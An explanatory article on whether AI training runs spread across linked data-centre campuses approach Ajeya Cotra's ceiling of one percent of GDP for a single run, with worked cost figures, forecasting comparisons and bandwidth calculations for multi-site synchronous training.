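# AI training runs spread across several data-centre campuses, and whether spending ceilings for a single run still apply

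## Training runs, data-centre campuses and the question of what to add up

Microsoft has large data-centre sites for artificial intelligence in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, Georgia. In November 2025, the company announced that a dedicated fibre-optic network joined the two sites, which the technology news site GeekWire reported were roughly 700 miles and five states apart. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and the first Wisconsin building has been fully operational since June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). The company wants these sites, and others still under construction, to train the same AI model together. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at its cloud business Azure, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

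Some forecasts of advanced AI assume that nobody will spend more than about one percent of a large country's GDP on a single training run. Whether a run spread over several campuses comes near that ceiling depends on engineering, prices and which spending is counted as part of the run.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the model's output for any input. Training is the search for good values for these numbers, and a training run is the computation that produces one model's weights.

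Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps. At each step, the computers run the model on a batch, a portion of the training data, and measure the error, which is how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. They then calculate the gradient, which gives how much, and in which direction, a small change in each weight would change the error. They shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then go on to the next batch.

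A model that multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose *w* is 2 and the batch holds two examples: an input of 2 with the correct answer 6, and an input of 1 with the correct answer 3. The model outputs 4 and 2, both too low. If the error is the square of the difference between output and answer, its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × input × (output − answer), which is −8 for the first example and −2 for the second. The gradient for the batch is the average, −5. Multiplying the gradient by a step size of 0.05 and subtracting the result from *w* moves *w* from 2 to 2.25, closer to the correct value of 3.

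Two computers can split the examples, with one working out the −8 and the other the −2. Once they have exchanged those numbers, each can use the average to arrive at 2.25. Large runs divide much of their work this way. As Microsoft describes it, each chip computes on its own slice of the data and shares the result with all the others, and then all of them update the model at the same time, so a slow link anywhere leaves the other chips idle. The two computers would get the same result in different states as in one room, but they would wait longer for each other's numbers.

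Developers usually train a large model in phases. In pretraining, which comes first, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of text, which supplies the right answers. Reinforcement learning comes later and has no such supplied answers. The model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts, such as a piece of code or the solution to a mathematical problem. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and the next update adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating rollouts only requires running the model, not computing gradients, so it can be done on different machines from the ones that update the weights.

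The phrase "one job" is therefore ambiguous. The article that quotes Speirs on one job also describes AI training as "no longer a single, monolithic job", and lists pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on smaller, selected data), reinforcement learning, evaluation and the generation of synthetic training data, which all have different requirements. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a technical account by the executive Scott Guthrie, presents the network between the sites as a way to allocate such varied workloads among them. Training can be one job in one sense and several workloads in another. Chips that generate rollouts in Georgia for a model whose weights change in Wisconsin contribute to the same model as the Wisconsin chips, but the two groups are not splitting a batch, and it is arguable whether they belong to the same run.

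### Operations, chips and megawatts

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the computation used to train recent frontier models, the most capable of their time, at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth performed one of these calculations each second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

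FLOP counts the total operations in a training run, and FLOP per second measures how fast chips perform them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a combined speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for the 25,000 chips on which OpenAI probably trained its 2023 model GPT-4, and 2 × 10²¹ for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. At those speeds, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 154 days on the GPT-4 chips and about 14 hours at Abilene. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A campus, meaning one data-centre site with its own power supply, can therefore be far bigger than a given run needs, and it can be used for many other things afterwards.

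The chips are accelerators, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators mount them in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A rack of the type Microsoft uses at these sites holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data centre.

Because the racks draw so much power, people give the size of a campus in units of electric power. At 140 kilowatts a rack, one megawatt (a million watts) can run about seven racks, or some 500 GPUs, and one gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) can run about half a million. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads raise a site's total power 20 to 50 percent above what its computing hardware needs, so a campus with one gigawatt in total could run between about 340,000 and 430,000 of these GPUs. The sites it covers range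 from under 50 megawatts, enough for a small city like Albany in New York, to over 1,000, enough for San Diego. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of these capacities because of idle time and maintenance. The largest planned site in the ranking by Epoch AI (2026) is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with a projected 2,263 megawatts for computing hardware alone.

Counting chips would seem the more natural measure, but chip generations differ a good deal in speed, and companies often don't disclose how many they have. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, a podcast interview with Microsoft's chief executive that opens with a tour of the Atlanta site, Guthrie declined to say how many racks one section of the building holds. Cooling equipment is harder to hide because it has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and it gives outsiders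 some clue to how much power the building uses.

Power is also the main reason to spread work over several campuses. Microsoft built far from Wisconsin because land and electricity were available elsewhere. Ostrovsky notes that training a frontier model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue, while the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts.

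It is less clear whether training runs already need more than one site. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says that training now takes the infrastructure of several data centres. But Epoch AI calculated in November 2025 that the largest run two years later would need the equivalent of about 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and that one planned Microsoft data centre would have double that capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power required for frontier training had been doubling every year as of 2025. The record for capacity at a single site has grown faster, doubling every ten months since mid-2024. A fibre link between two campuses therefore does not by itself show that any run has needed both.

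### Capital spending and running costs

Capital spending buys things that last, such as land, buildings, chips and network equipment. Running costs, mainly electricity, staff and repairs, recur for as long as the site operates. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's capital spending was more than $34 billion in the quarter before it announced the link, much of it for data centres and GPUs.

Capital makes up most of the cost of an AI campus. Computing equipment is the biggest expense in the data centre, according to Epoch AI, and Ostrovsky describes energy costs as small relative to hardware costs. Training can still use a lot of energy. The final training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, consumed as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Energy costs are fairly easy to assign to a particular run because it stops drawing power when it ends. Chip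 costs are harder to assign because the developer may have bought the chips before the run began, and most of them will still work when it is over.

### Why forecasters care about the price of one run

The price of a run limits the size of the largest one that anybody can afford. The relation is a plain multiplication:

largest affordable run (in FLOP) = money available for it × FLOP per dollar

Ajeya Cotra built a well-known forecast on this relation in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she means AI with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In a summary of the report, Epoch AI divides her framework into estimating how much computation, or compute, it would take to train such a model and estimating the year in which a developer could afford that much. Compute suits this kind of forecast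 partly because it has a generally accepted unit, which data and algorithms lack.

Affordability depends in turn on how fast algorithms improve, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much developers are willing to spend, which Cotra capped at one percent of the largest country's GDP. Below the cap, spending and FLOP per dollar can both rise, and the largest affordable run grows with their product. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as GDP, so nearly all further growth has to come from cheaper computation, whose price Cotra assumed would halve about every two and a half years. A forecaster who thinks spending is close to the cap will therefore expect a slowdown sooner than one who thinks it is far below it.

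The cap applies to a single training run, but a developer's total spending on research is much larger than its spending on any one run. Ostrovsky presents Epoch AI estimates that final training takes less than a quarter of compute spending on research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments, dead ends and models the companies never release.

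### Counting the sites and pricing them

How close a training job like the Wisconsin–Georgia one comes to the spending ceiling depends on whether linked sites count as one run and, if they do, how that run is priced.

The cost of a training run and the cost of the campuses it uses are separate questions, as a household example shows. A couple buys a van for $26,000 to move their daughter's furniture to another city. The move takes one week, and they keep the van for ten years for other uses. They had to find $26,000 before anything could move, but if they spread the price evenly over the van's 520 weeks, the move cost $50 plus fuel. A rental firm might have charged a few hundred dollars. All three figures are correct. The purchase price matters to a couple wondering whether they can raise the money, the $50 to one working out what the move used up, and the rental price to one without a van.

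Suppose the furniture does not fit, and they buy a second van of the same kind. If both vans carry furniture to the same flat on the same day, most people would call it one delivery. But the second van might instead bring packing boxes to the people loading the first, or spend the week on an unrelated errand. How many vans belong to the delivery depends on what each van did. Knowing that number does not settle the price, because two vans cost $52,000 to buy, but a week's use accounts for $100 of that. Someone who decides to charge $50 per van per week must still work out whether to count one van or two.

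In this example, the count changes the bill by a factor of 2, and the choice of price changes it by a factor of 520. The prices differ much less for a training run, which can occupy its chips for weeks or months of a working life of several years. The choice of price may still matter more than adding a second campus.

Microsoft does not expect its sites to serve one workload forever. Patel asked Nadella whether the bandwidth between the two regions was a bet on a huge model that would need both for training. Nadella replied that the goal was to combine the sites' computing power for a large training job, but that Microsoft would then use them for generating data and for inference, which means running finished models for users. This was a statement of plans, so it does not establish that any model has trained across both regions, but it is a reason not to assign the full cost of both to the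 first model that does.

When forecasters multiply a spending ceiling by FLOP per dollar, both figures have to count costs in the same way. A forecaster might calculate FLOP per dollar from all the work a chip does in its lifetime, which makes computation look cheap, and then compare the full purchase price of every linked campus with the ceiling, which makes a run look expensive. This charges one run for the hardware's whole life, though the run uses only part of it. The full price still has some relevance for a developer that has to build its own campuses before it can train on them, because it needs the whole sum up front, however small a share of the hardware's life one run uses.

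## Where the ceiling of one percent of GDP comes from

Training costs have grown so quickly that a forecast without a limit soon predicts impossible spending. *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the earlier trend and found that the cost of one cutting-edge model would exceed US GDP in June 2026. Falling prices would delay that date only to November 2026 if the computation available per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. June 2026 has passed without anyone spending the equivalent of US GDP, $31 trillion, on a model. Because the trend could not continue indefinitely, a forecaster who uses it needs a rough estimate of the spending level at which it stops.

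In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra set the limit at one percent of the largest country's GDP. She started from what a government had been willing to spend on very large technical projects, raised the figure because AI might be worth more, and estimated how much of such a budget would pay for the final training run. Each step involves a good deal of judgement.

### From two megaprojects to one training run

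In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (AXRP, 2021), Cotra said she was estimating the cost "in terms of computation to train a single model", many copies of which would then work throughout the economy. Her figure therefore leaves out researchers' salaries, experiments before the run and the cost of operating the copies.

She began with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. They suggested to her that a government could spend around 0.75 percent of GDP a year for about four years, or 3 percent of one year's GDP in total. Transformative AI would probably be more valuable than either project, both economically and strategically, so she raised this to 1 percent a year for five years. That makes 5 percent of one year's GDP for the whole project. She then assumed that the whole project would cost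 five times as much as the computation for its final run:

ceiling for the final run = (1% of GDP a year × 5 years) ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP

The ceiling of one percent of GDP is a total for one run, not a yearly rate of spending. It equals the project's yearly rate only because Cotra happened to choose five both for the project's length in years and for the ratio of the project's total cost to the run's cost. With a ratio of ten, the same project would leave half a percent of GDP for the run.

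The Manhattan Project and Apollo differed more in cost than the single figure of 0.75 percent suggests. Hadshar (2023) quotes the report's figures in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's estimates with those from a forecasting tournament. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. The annual averages are 0.34 percent and 0.9 percent, so 0.75 percent is closer to Apollo's. If Cotra had made no allowance for the greater value of AI, dividing the total cost by five would have given a ceiling of 0.34 percent of GDP using the Manhattan Project alone, or 0.72 percent using Apollo alone.

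### When spending would reach the ceiling

In Cotra's model, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, spending on such runs doubles every two years at first, and GDP grows by 3 percent a year. All amounts are in 2020 dollars.

These numbers give a rough date for the meeting of the two curves. One percent of US GDP was about $210 billion in 2020, and 3 percent growth takes it to about $243 billion in 2025. If *n* is the number of years after 2025, and the amounts are in billions of dollars, spending meets the ceiling when

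2^(n/2) = 243 × 1.03^n

which happens when *n* is a little over 17. A run would therefore reach the ceiling in about 2042, at a cost of some $400 billion in 2020 dollars.

That date is somewhat too early for the model itself, in which spending grows more slowly as it nears the limit. Cotra's text also implies slower growth. She estimated that an AI project would be willing to spend about $100 billion on the computation for a transformative model by 2040, whereas doubling every two years would give $181 billion. If spending grew steadily to $100 billion in 2040 and continued at the same rate, it would reach the ceiling around 2045. Hadshar lists a doubling time of 2.5 years from 2025 onwards, a reading that Cotra confirmed made sense, and this moves the date to about 2047. The inputs don't support an estimate much more precise than the mid-2040s.

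Cotra based the $100 billion on what a company could raise, whereas the ceiling is based on what a government had spent. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each had more than $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies tended to be worth about ten times their cash, and she thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for such a project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy over the following twenty years. She therefore guessed that by about 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project, with perhaps $100 billion of it going to the final run.

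Past growth was much faster than a doubling every two years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, the cost of computation for final runs roughly tripled each year between 2009 and July 2022, rising by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year. On that trend, a run would cost more than $233 billion, one percent of US GDP in 2021, by 2032. After adjusting the trend, the author guessed 2040. Fortune (2024) reported a later projection that a single run would cost $140 billion by 2030, whereas doubling every two years from Cotra's starting point gives less than $6 billion for that year. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, described the projection as "a naive extrapolation based on historical data", so it is a poor reason to expect the ceiling to matter by 2030. But the gap between the two figures shows how much Cotra's date depends on the slowdown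 she assumed would begin in 2025.

US GDP is now about $31 trillion a year, so the ceiling is about $310 billion in today's dollars. That is about a third higher than Epoch AI's figure of $233 billion, because of inflation as well as economic growth.

### The price of computation that Cotra used

Cotra used the price of renting chips to work out how large a run the ceiling allows. In a 2022 update that Hadshar quotes, Cotra explained that her 2020 figures used a rental price of about $1 an hour for a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. She had also assumed that developers would get about a third of the chip's rated speed in practice. Nvidia rates the V100 at up to 125 trillion operations a second for the kind of arithmetic that training uses. Running at a third of that speed for an hour gives 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

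Her report's figures for AlphaStar, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the computer game StarCraft II, are consistent with this price. She put the final training run at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and about $1 million, or 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The difference is well within the rounding, so she probably costed AlphaStar on a similar basis.

The 2022 update made three corrections to the price of computation. The newer A100 chip, which came out just after the report, was two to three times as powerful per dollar. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rent that Cotra had assumed. Developers had also learned to use chips better, reaching perhaps half of the rated speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections multiply the computation per dollar by 6 to 13.5. Cotra's forecast for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a factor of 9.5.

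The corrections left the ceiling at one percent of GDP, but they increased the size of the largest run it would allow at 2025 prices almost tenfold between the two versions of the forecast. Choosing between a ceiling of 1 percent and one of 0.7 percent makes far less difference.

Cotra priced computation at its rent, so the cost to compare with her ceiling is the rent for the hours that a run uses. Her list of an AI project's other expenses includes salaries, data, training environments and the computation for smaller experiments. It does not list data centres separately, since the rent already includes a share of their cost. However, the historical projects she used to set the size of the ceiling bought their equipment rather than renting it. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into building and operating uranium-enrichment and plutonium plants, which it could not have rented.

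The number can still be useful despite this mismatch, because a government deciding how much of its national income to commit may not care whether the money goes to builders or to a cloud provider. But the mismatch also allows the ceiling to be read as a limit on construction spending, which fits Cotra's historical examples but not the prices in her model.

### Are the bomb and the Moon the right comparison?

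The United States built the atomic bomb during a world war and went to the Moon in competition with the Soviet Union. Its government could tax, borrow and give orders to support both projects. It is far from obvious that anyone would make an effort of that size to train a model.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Cotra's draft, thought her spending figures were closer to upper bounds than to predictions. He compared the early part of her spending path with Google's budget. If a whole project costs ten times its final run, a $1 billion run means a $10 billion project. Such a project would have taken about 40 percent of Google's yearly research and development budget, then $26 billion, or 2 percent of the company's total spending over four years. Shah did not rule out a project of that size by 2025, but he found the figure remarkably high for something expected within five years.

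Rose Hadshar also regards spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo as an upper bound. She argues that governments may never get involved in this way, and that a company could spend one percent of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated. She agrees with Cotra that spending above one percent is unlikely, but her median guess would be lower.

In Cotra's model, spending stays at the ceiling once it gets there, so from the 2040s onwards the figure she called a maximum is also her prediction. Calling it a maximum therefore doesn't fully answer Shah's and Hadshar's objection, which matters most for those later decades. Before then, spending is so far below the ceiling that halving the ceiling would make no difference for a long time. Spending that doubles every two years would reach half a percent of GDP in 2040, about two years before it would reach one percent.

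Companies also spend much more than they did when Shah made his calculation. Microsoft's capital spending of more than $34 billion in a single quarter of 2025 was over three times the cost of his hypothetical project. Four such quarters would come to $136 billion, or 0.44 percent of US GDP. Only some of that money could count towards one model, but the total makes it hard to maintain that only a state at war could find money on this scale.

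A national project might also be less extreme than the comparison with Apollo suggests. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that a US government project could carry out a very large training run while spending a smaller share of GDP each year than NASA did during Apollo. Pooling the country's computing resources under one organisation would alone bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. One weakness the article acknowledges is that the events leading to a national project might include a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, so chips could be scarcest when the government was most willing to pay for them.

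In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that individual training clusters will cost more than $1 trillion by the end of the decade and need over 20 percent of US electricity production. A trillion dollars is more than 3 percent of US GDP, but it is the price of the cluster, not the rent for a single run, so his forecast does not contradict the ceiling. If he is right, the first run on such a cluster might still cost less than $310 billion at rental prices.

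A more basic objection is that history may be the wrong guide to what somebody would pay for a machine that could transform the economy. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that the effects of AI could raise the spending limit arbitrarily high. Cotra saw room for another method, which would estimate how much value a transformative model creates and how much of it the developer could keep, then calculate what a rational company should invest. She expected real companies to invest less than this figure more often than they exceeded it, because they might be unable to raise enough capital. That seems a fair reason not to replace the ceiling with the expected profit, but it is also a reason to expect the ceiling to move, because capital becomes easier to raise as AI products bring in money.

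The ceiling is a share of US GDP, but the companies that train the largest models sell to the whole world, and their fortunes may depend more on the global economy than on the US economy. US GDP is about a quarter of world output, so one percent of world output would give a ceiling about four times as high. Spending that doubles every two years would take roughly four more years to reach it. Cotra considered using world output, but whenever she did, she also wanted to lower the percentage, because she thought coordination across the world would be weaker than coordination on the scale of a nation, even if the group was not literally a nation. She kept US GDP because it offered more historical comparisons, and said she felt quite uncertain about the choice.

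### How much of a project is the final run?

The last step in the derivation, dividing by five, has the least historical evidence to support it. In 2020, Cotra estimated that the total cost of a project was 10 to 100 times the cost of the computation for its final run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10, because the incentive to reduce it grows with the size of the run. A developer can afford to spend ten times as much on preparation when the final run costs $1 million, but doing so for a $100 billion run would cost a trillion dollars.

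Ostrovsky puts final training at less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Total research computing is therefore more than four times final training, before adding salaries or data, so a factor of five looks rather low for these companies.

The estimates depend on which runs count as final, though. Epoch AI took OpenAI's reported spending on computing in 2024, nearly all of it for rented cloud capacity, and estimated the cost of the final runs behind models that OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This definition excludes trial runs, as well as any large run whose model OpenAI chose not to release, even if the run itself was similar to those that were counted.

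A year of company spending also covers more than one project. Epoch AI's estimate includes the final runs of several models, so the ratio of all research spending to the largest run alone must be higher than its ratio to all final runs combined. But much of the research serves more than one model, including some not yet trained, so attributing all of it to the largest run would exaggerate what that run needed. The evidence is consistent with any ratio of about five or more. We cannot tell from it whether the ratio would fall, as Cotra expected, in a project hundreds of times larger.

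The ceiling is quite sensitive to this ratio. The table applies ratios from Cotra's range to her historical projects and to the larger budget she settled on, with US GDP at $31 trillion. The amounts are ceilings for the final run in billions of today's dollars.

| Whole project, as a share of one year's GDP | All-in cost 2 times the final run | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manhattan Project, 1.7% | 264 | 105 | 53 |
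| 0.75% a year for four years, 3% | 465 | 186 | 93 |
| Apollo, 3.6% | 558 | 223 | 112 |
| Cotra's AI project, 5% | 775 | 310 | 155 |

Only three of the twelve combinations give a higher ceiling than Cotra's $310 billion, and all three assume that the project spends half of its money on the final run. Nothing known about present developers suggests a share that large. On Cotra's premises, a moderately lower ceiling is therefore easier to defend than a higher one. Anyone arguing for a higher ceiling has to reject those premises, for instance by denying that past megaprojects are much of a guide to AI.

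### What forecasters expected, and what happened

Cotra's path can also be compared with independent forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. One question was how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

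The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, against Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. They also expected much slower growth afterwards. Hadshar calculates a doubling time of 8.4 years from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, which implies that the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. If spending on the largest run kept growing at that pace and GDP grew by 3 percent a year, it would not reach one percent of GDP until about 2190, so under this forecast the exact height of the ceiling would not matter in practice.

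Many of the superforecasters started from the cost of runs at the time and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra estimated what a company might eventually be able to pay and worked backwards. Participants who gave low figures pointed out that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting back. Some thought that runs longer than a few months were unwise, which would limit spending on any single run. Others expected AI systems to become modular, so that total spending could rise greatly while each experiment stayed small.

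By July 2023, Hadshar reported, the estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date had already passed the superforecasters' low median forecast for the end of 2024. That run was GPT-4's, at an estimated $40 million to $50 million. OpenAI trained the model in 2022, before the tournament closed, but announced it only in 2023. The participants were partly unlucky in their timing, but their method would have failed anyway, because they took a pause in published costs as a sign of what developers would pay next.

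Cotra's $1 billion was more than ten times too high at that point, with two years still to run. She had become less confident in it in 2022, after a market fall that hit technology companies hard. Secrecy could explain some of the gap, because she expected the most expensive runs to be for models that companies kept private, and guessed that these might cost 2 to 8 times as much as AlphaStar had. Multiplying the superforecasters' $35 million by 8, the top of that range, gives $280 million, close to the $300 million she gave as a conservative forecast.

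Converting the $1 billion into computation allows a comparison with more recent models. At the price that Cotra forecast in 2020, it would have bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Ostrovsky's figure for recent frontier models, 10²⁶ FLOP, would have cost $250 million at the same price. Since that is a round number for a group of models, and the largest run among them may have been several times bigger, the 2020 forecast came fairly close to the amount of computation that developers used. Cotra's later version kept the $1 billion but made computation much cheaper. At the revised price, $1 billion would have bought 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly forty times Ostrovsky's figure, so her original forecast of computation holds up better.

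Cotra erred in the opposite direction on the pace of growth. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2025 check by John Crox, who found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections based on the companies' plans. Effective compute grows through higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Cotra's path has spending grow by a factor of only about 1.4 a year after 2025. If spending continues to grow at its recent rate even for a short time, a run will approach the ceiling well before the 2040s.

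How much the ceiling matters for a forecast of advanced AI depends on how much computation the forecaster thinks is necessary. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending contributed more to the delay than any other input. But Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required, which range over many orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is near the bottom of that range, developers can afford the run while spending is still far below one percent of GDP.

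## How one model can be trained at several distant sites

A developer that can afford a larger run than any single site can power can divide the work among several campuses. The campuses then have to keep exchanging results over links much slower than the wiring inside a building. How much this slows the run depends on what they exchange and how often. Some methods reduce the traffic but risk producing a slightly worse model.

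### Splitting every batch

Synchronous data-parallel training applies the method that Microsoft describes for chips to whole sites. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes a share of each batch in proportion to its computing power, and calculates a gradient, which contains one number for every weight in the model. The sites then average their gradients in proportion to the data each processed and all make the same update, so their copies stay identical. Splitting the work this way doesn't make the model worse, but the sites have to wait for one another at every step. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) point out that a single chip running 10 percent slow makes the whole run 10 percent slower.

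Developers also have to divide a large model within each site, because it doesn't fit into one chip's memory. The chips that hold its parts need especially fast connections, so it makes sense to keep them close together. According to the technical report *Gemini* (2023), Google split Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, among the chips of a superpod, a tightly connected group. It split only the training data between superpods in different data centres.

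The time for one exchange between sites is roughly

synchronisation time = fibre delay + (update size ÷ bandwidth)

The fibre delay is the time a signal needs to travel the distance, about 5 microseconds per kilometre. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link can carry each second. Splitting batches between sites works well if the synchronisation time is small compared with the computing time in each step. A quarter-second exchange lengthens a five-second step by 5 percent, but it doubles a step that takes a quarter of a second to compute.

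### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis from October 2025, applies this condition to a run about 100 times the size of Grok 4's, which was then the largest. The design uses 23 sites beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia and Pennsylvania. Each plant has 300 to 800 megawatts of seldom-used capacity, and together they have slightly more than 10 gigawatts. A 4,800-kilometre fibre ring joins the sites. Epoch AI doesn't expect these plants to be available, but takes them as a sign that companies could find that much power in the region.

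Ten gigawatts would power about 3.7 million GPUs, which would complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30 percent of their rated speed. Epoch AI assumes that all of this computation goes into pretraining one model, deliberately choosing the hardest case for the links between sites. It expects a real developer to use much of such a cluster to generate data and rollouts, which are easier to spread out.

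The imagined model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are small fragments of text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights, here 4 trillion, to process each token. The amount of computation depends on those 4 trillion, but the sites must exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. A model with only 4 trillion weights, all used for every token, would need about the same computation, but its sites would exchange one-eighteenth as much data in each update.

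Larger batches mean fewer exchanges. Beyond a certain point, known as the critical batch size, more data in a batch hardly improves the gradient, so the extra computation is largely wasted. Epoch AI extrapolates from research in which this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, and arrives at batches of 1.1 billion tokens. This gives

number of steps = 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens ≈ 1.8 million

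time per step = 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

If the sites split each batch in proportion to their power capacity, the smallest site, near Rockford, Illinois, processes about 34 million tokens per step, and the largest, at Rock Springs, Maryland, processes about 85 million.

The sites then pass pieces of the gradient around the ring in both directions, adding their own contributions, until every site has the total. In the course of this, each link carries roughly one complete gradient each way. At 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion numbers, that is about 1.15 petabits, where a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits. The design gives each link a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second, so

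fibre delay = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

transmission time = 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

The switches at all 23 sites add less than a millisecond. An exchange therefore takes about 215 milliseconds, or 4.5 percent of the time per step, which meets Epoch AI's target of at most 5 percent. The run would take up to five days longer than on one campus, even if all computing stopped during each exchange. In practice, a site can start sending the gradient for the model's last layers while it is still computing the rest.

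### What happens with slower links or smaller batches

A bandwidth of 6 petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought that companies could soon reach about 5 petabits per second between campuses in the same region, but only 1 petabit per second between regions. The table applies the formula to lower bandwidths, including the tenfold reduction to 0.6 and MAREA's 0.2, with the rest of the design unchanged and no overlap between computing and communication.

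| Bandwidth (petabits per second) | Synchronisation time (seconds) | Added time | Length of the run (days) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 0.22 | 4.5% | 105 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 25% | 125 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 41% | 141 |
| 0.2 | 5.78 | 122% | 222 |

With a tenth of the bandwidth, the run takes nearly six weeks longer than on one campus. Overlapping the exchange with the computing could recover a good part of that time, since the exchange takes 1.94 seconds and the computing takes 4.8 seconds. At MAREA's bandwidth, even perfect overlap would not eliminate the delay, because the exchange takes longer than the computing.

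Distance matters much less. Doubling the ring to 9,600 kilometres would add another 24 milliseconds, or half a percent of a step. This seems to conflict with Patel and colleagues, who expected delay rather than bandwidth to be the limit in the long run. They calculated a round trip of 43.2 milliseconds between the US east and west coasts, and thought this would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. In Epoch AI's design, that delay would be less than 1 percent of a step.

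Delay is therefore a more serious problem when batches are small, because each step is shorter. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the 10-gigawatt cluster would compute each step in 0.27 seconds. The exchange would add about 80 percent to this time. The fibre delay alone would add 9 percent, so no increase in bandwidth could bring the overhead below 5 percent.

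DeepSeek-V3 also had far less training data, 14.8 trillion tokens, and smaller batches suit a smaller dataset. Scaling up its batch by the same square-root rule gives about 730 million tokens, steps of about 3.2 seconds and an overhead of about 7 percent. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size well beyond any that developers have published, but the design would still work tolerably well if the true limit were somewhat lower.

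### The cost of the link, and the case for one campus

Laying fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre. With the cable included, the whole ring costs roughly $290 million. Each site also needs about 240 switches at around $20,000 each, which adds $120 million across all 23 sites. The total of $410 million is less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion that the buildings would cost, excluding chips.

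Links with a tenth of the bandwidth would save only about $140 million, because most of the cost is in digging the trench. A developer that can afford the campuses has little reason to accept a run 41 days longer to save that much. Getting the fibre soon enough may be the harder problem, since Patel and colleagues note that regulation and construction take time.

Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get the power. Long links can fail, and they complicate scheduling, saving progress and keeping the sites synchronised. A company with several sites needs permits in several states, and skilled labour and materials at each site. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, and a future method that needs much more communication might work only there. The data-centre company Crusoe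 has designed a site in Wyoming that could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts.

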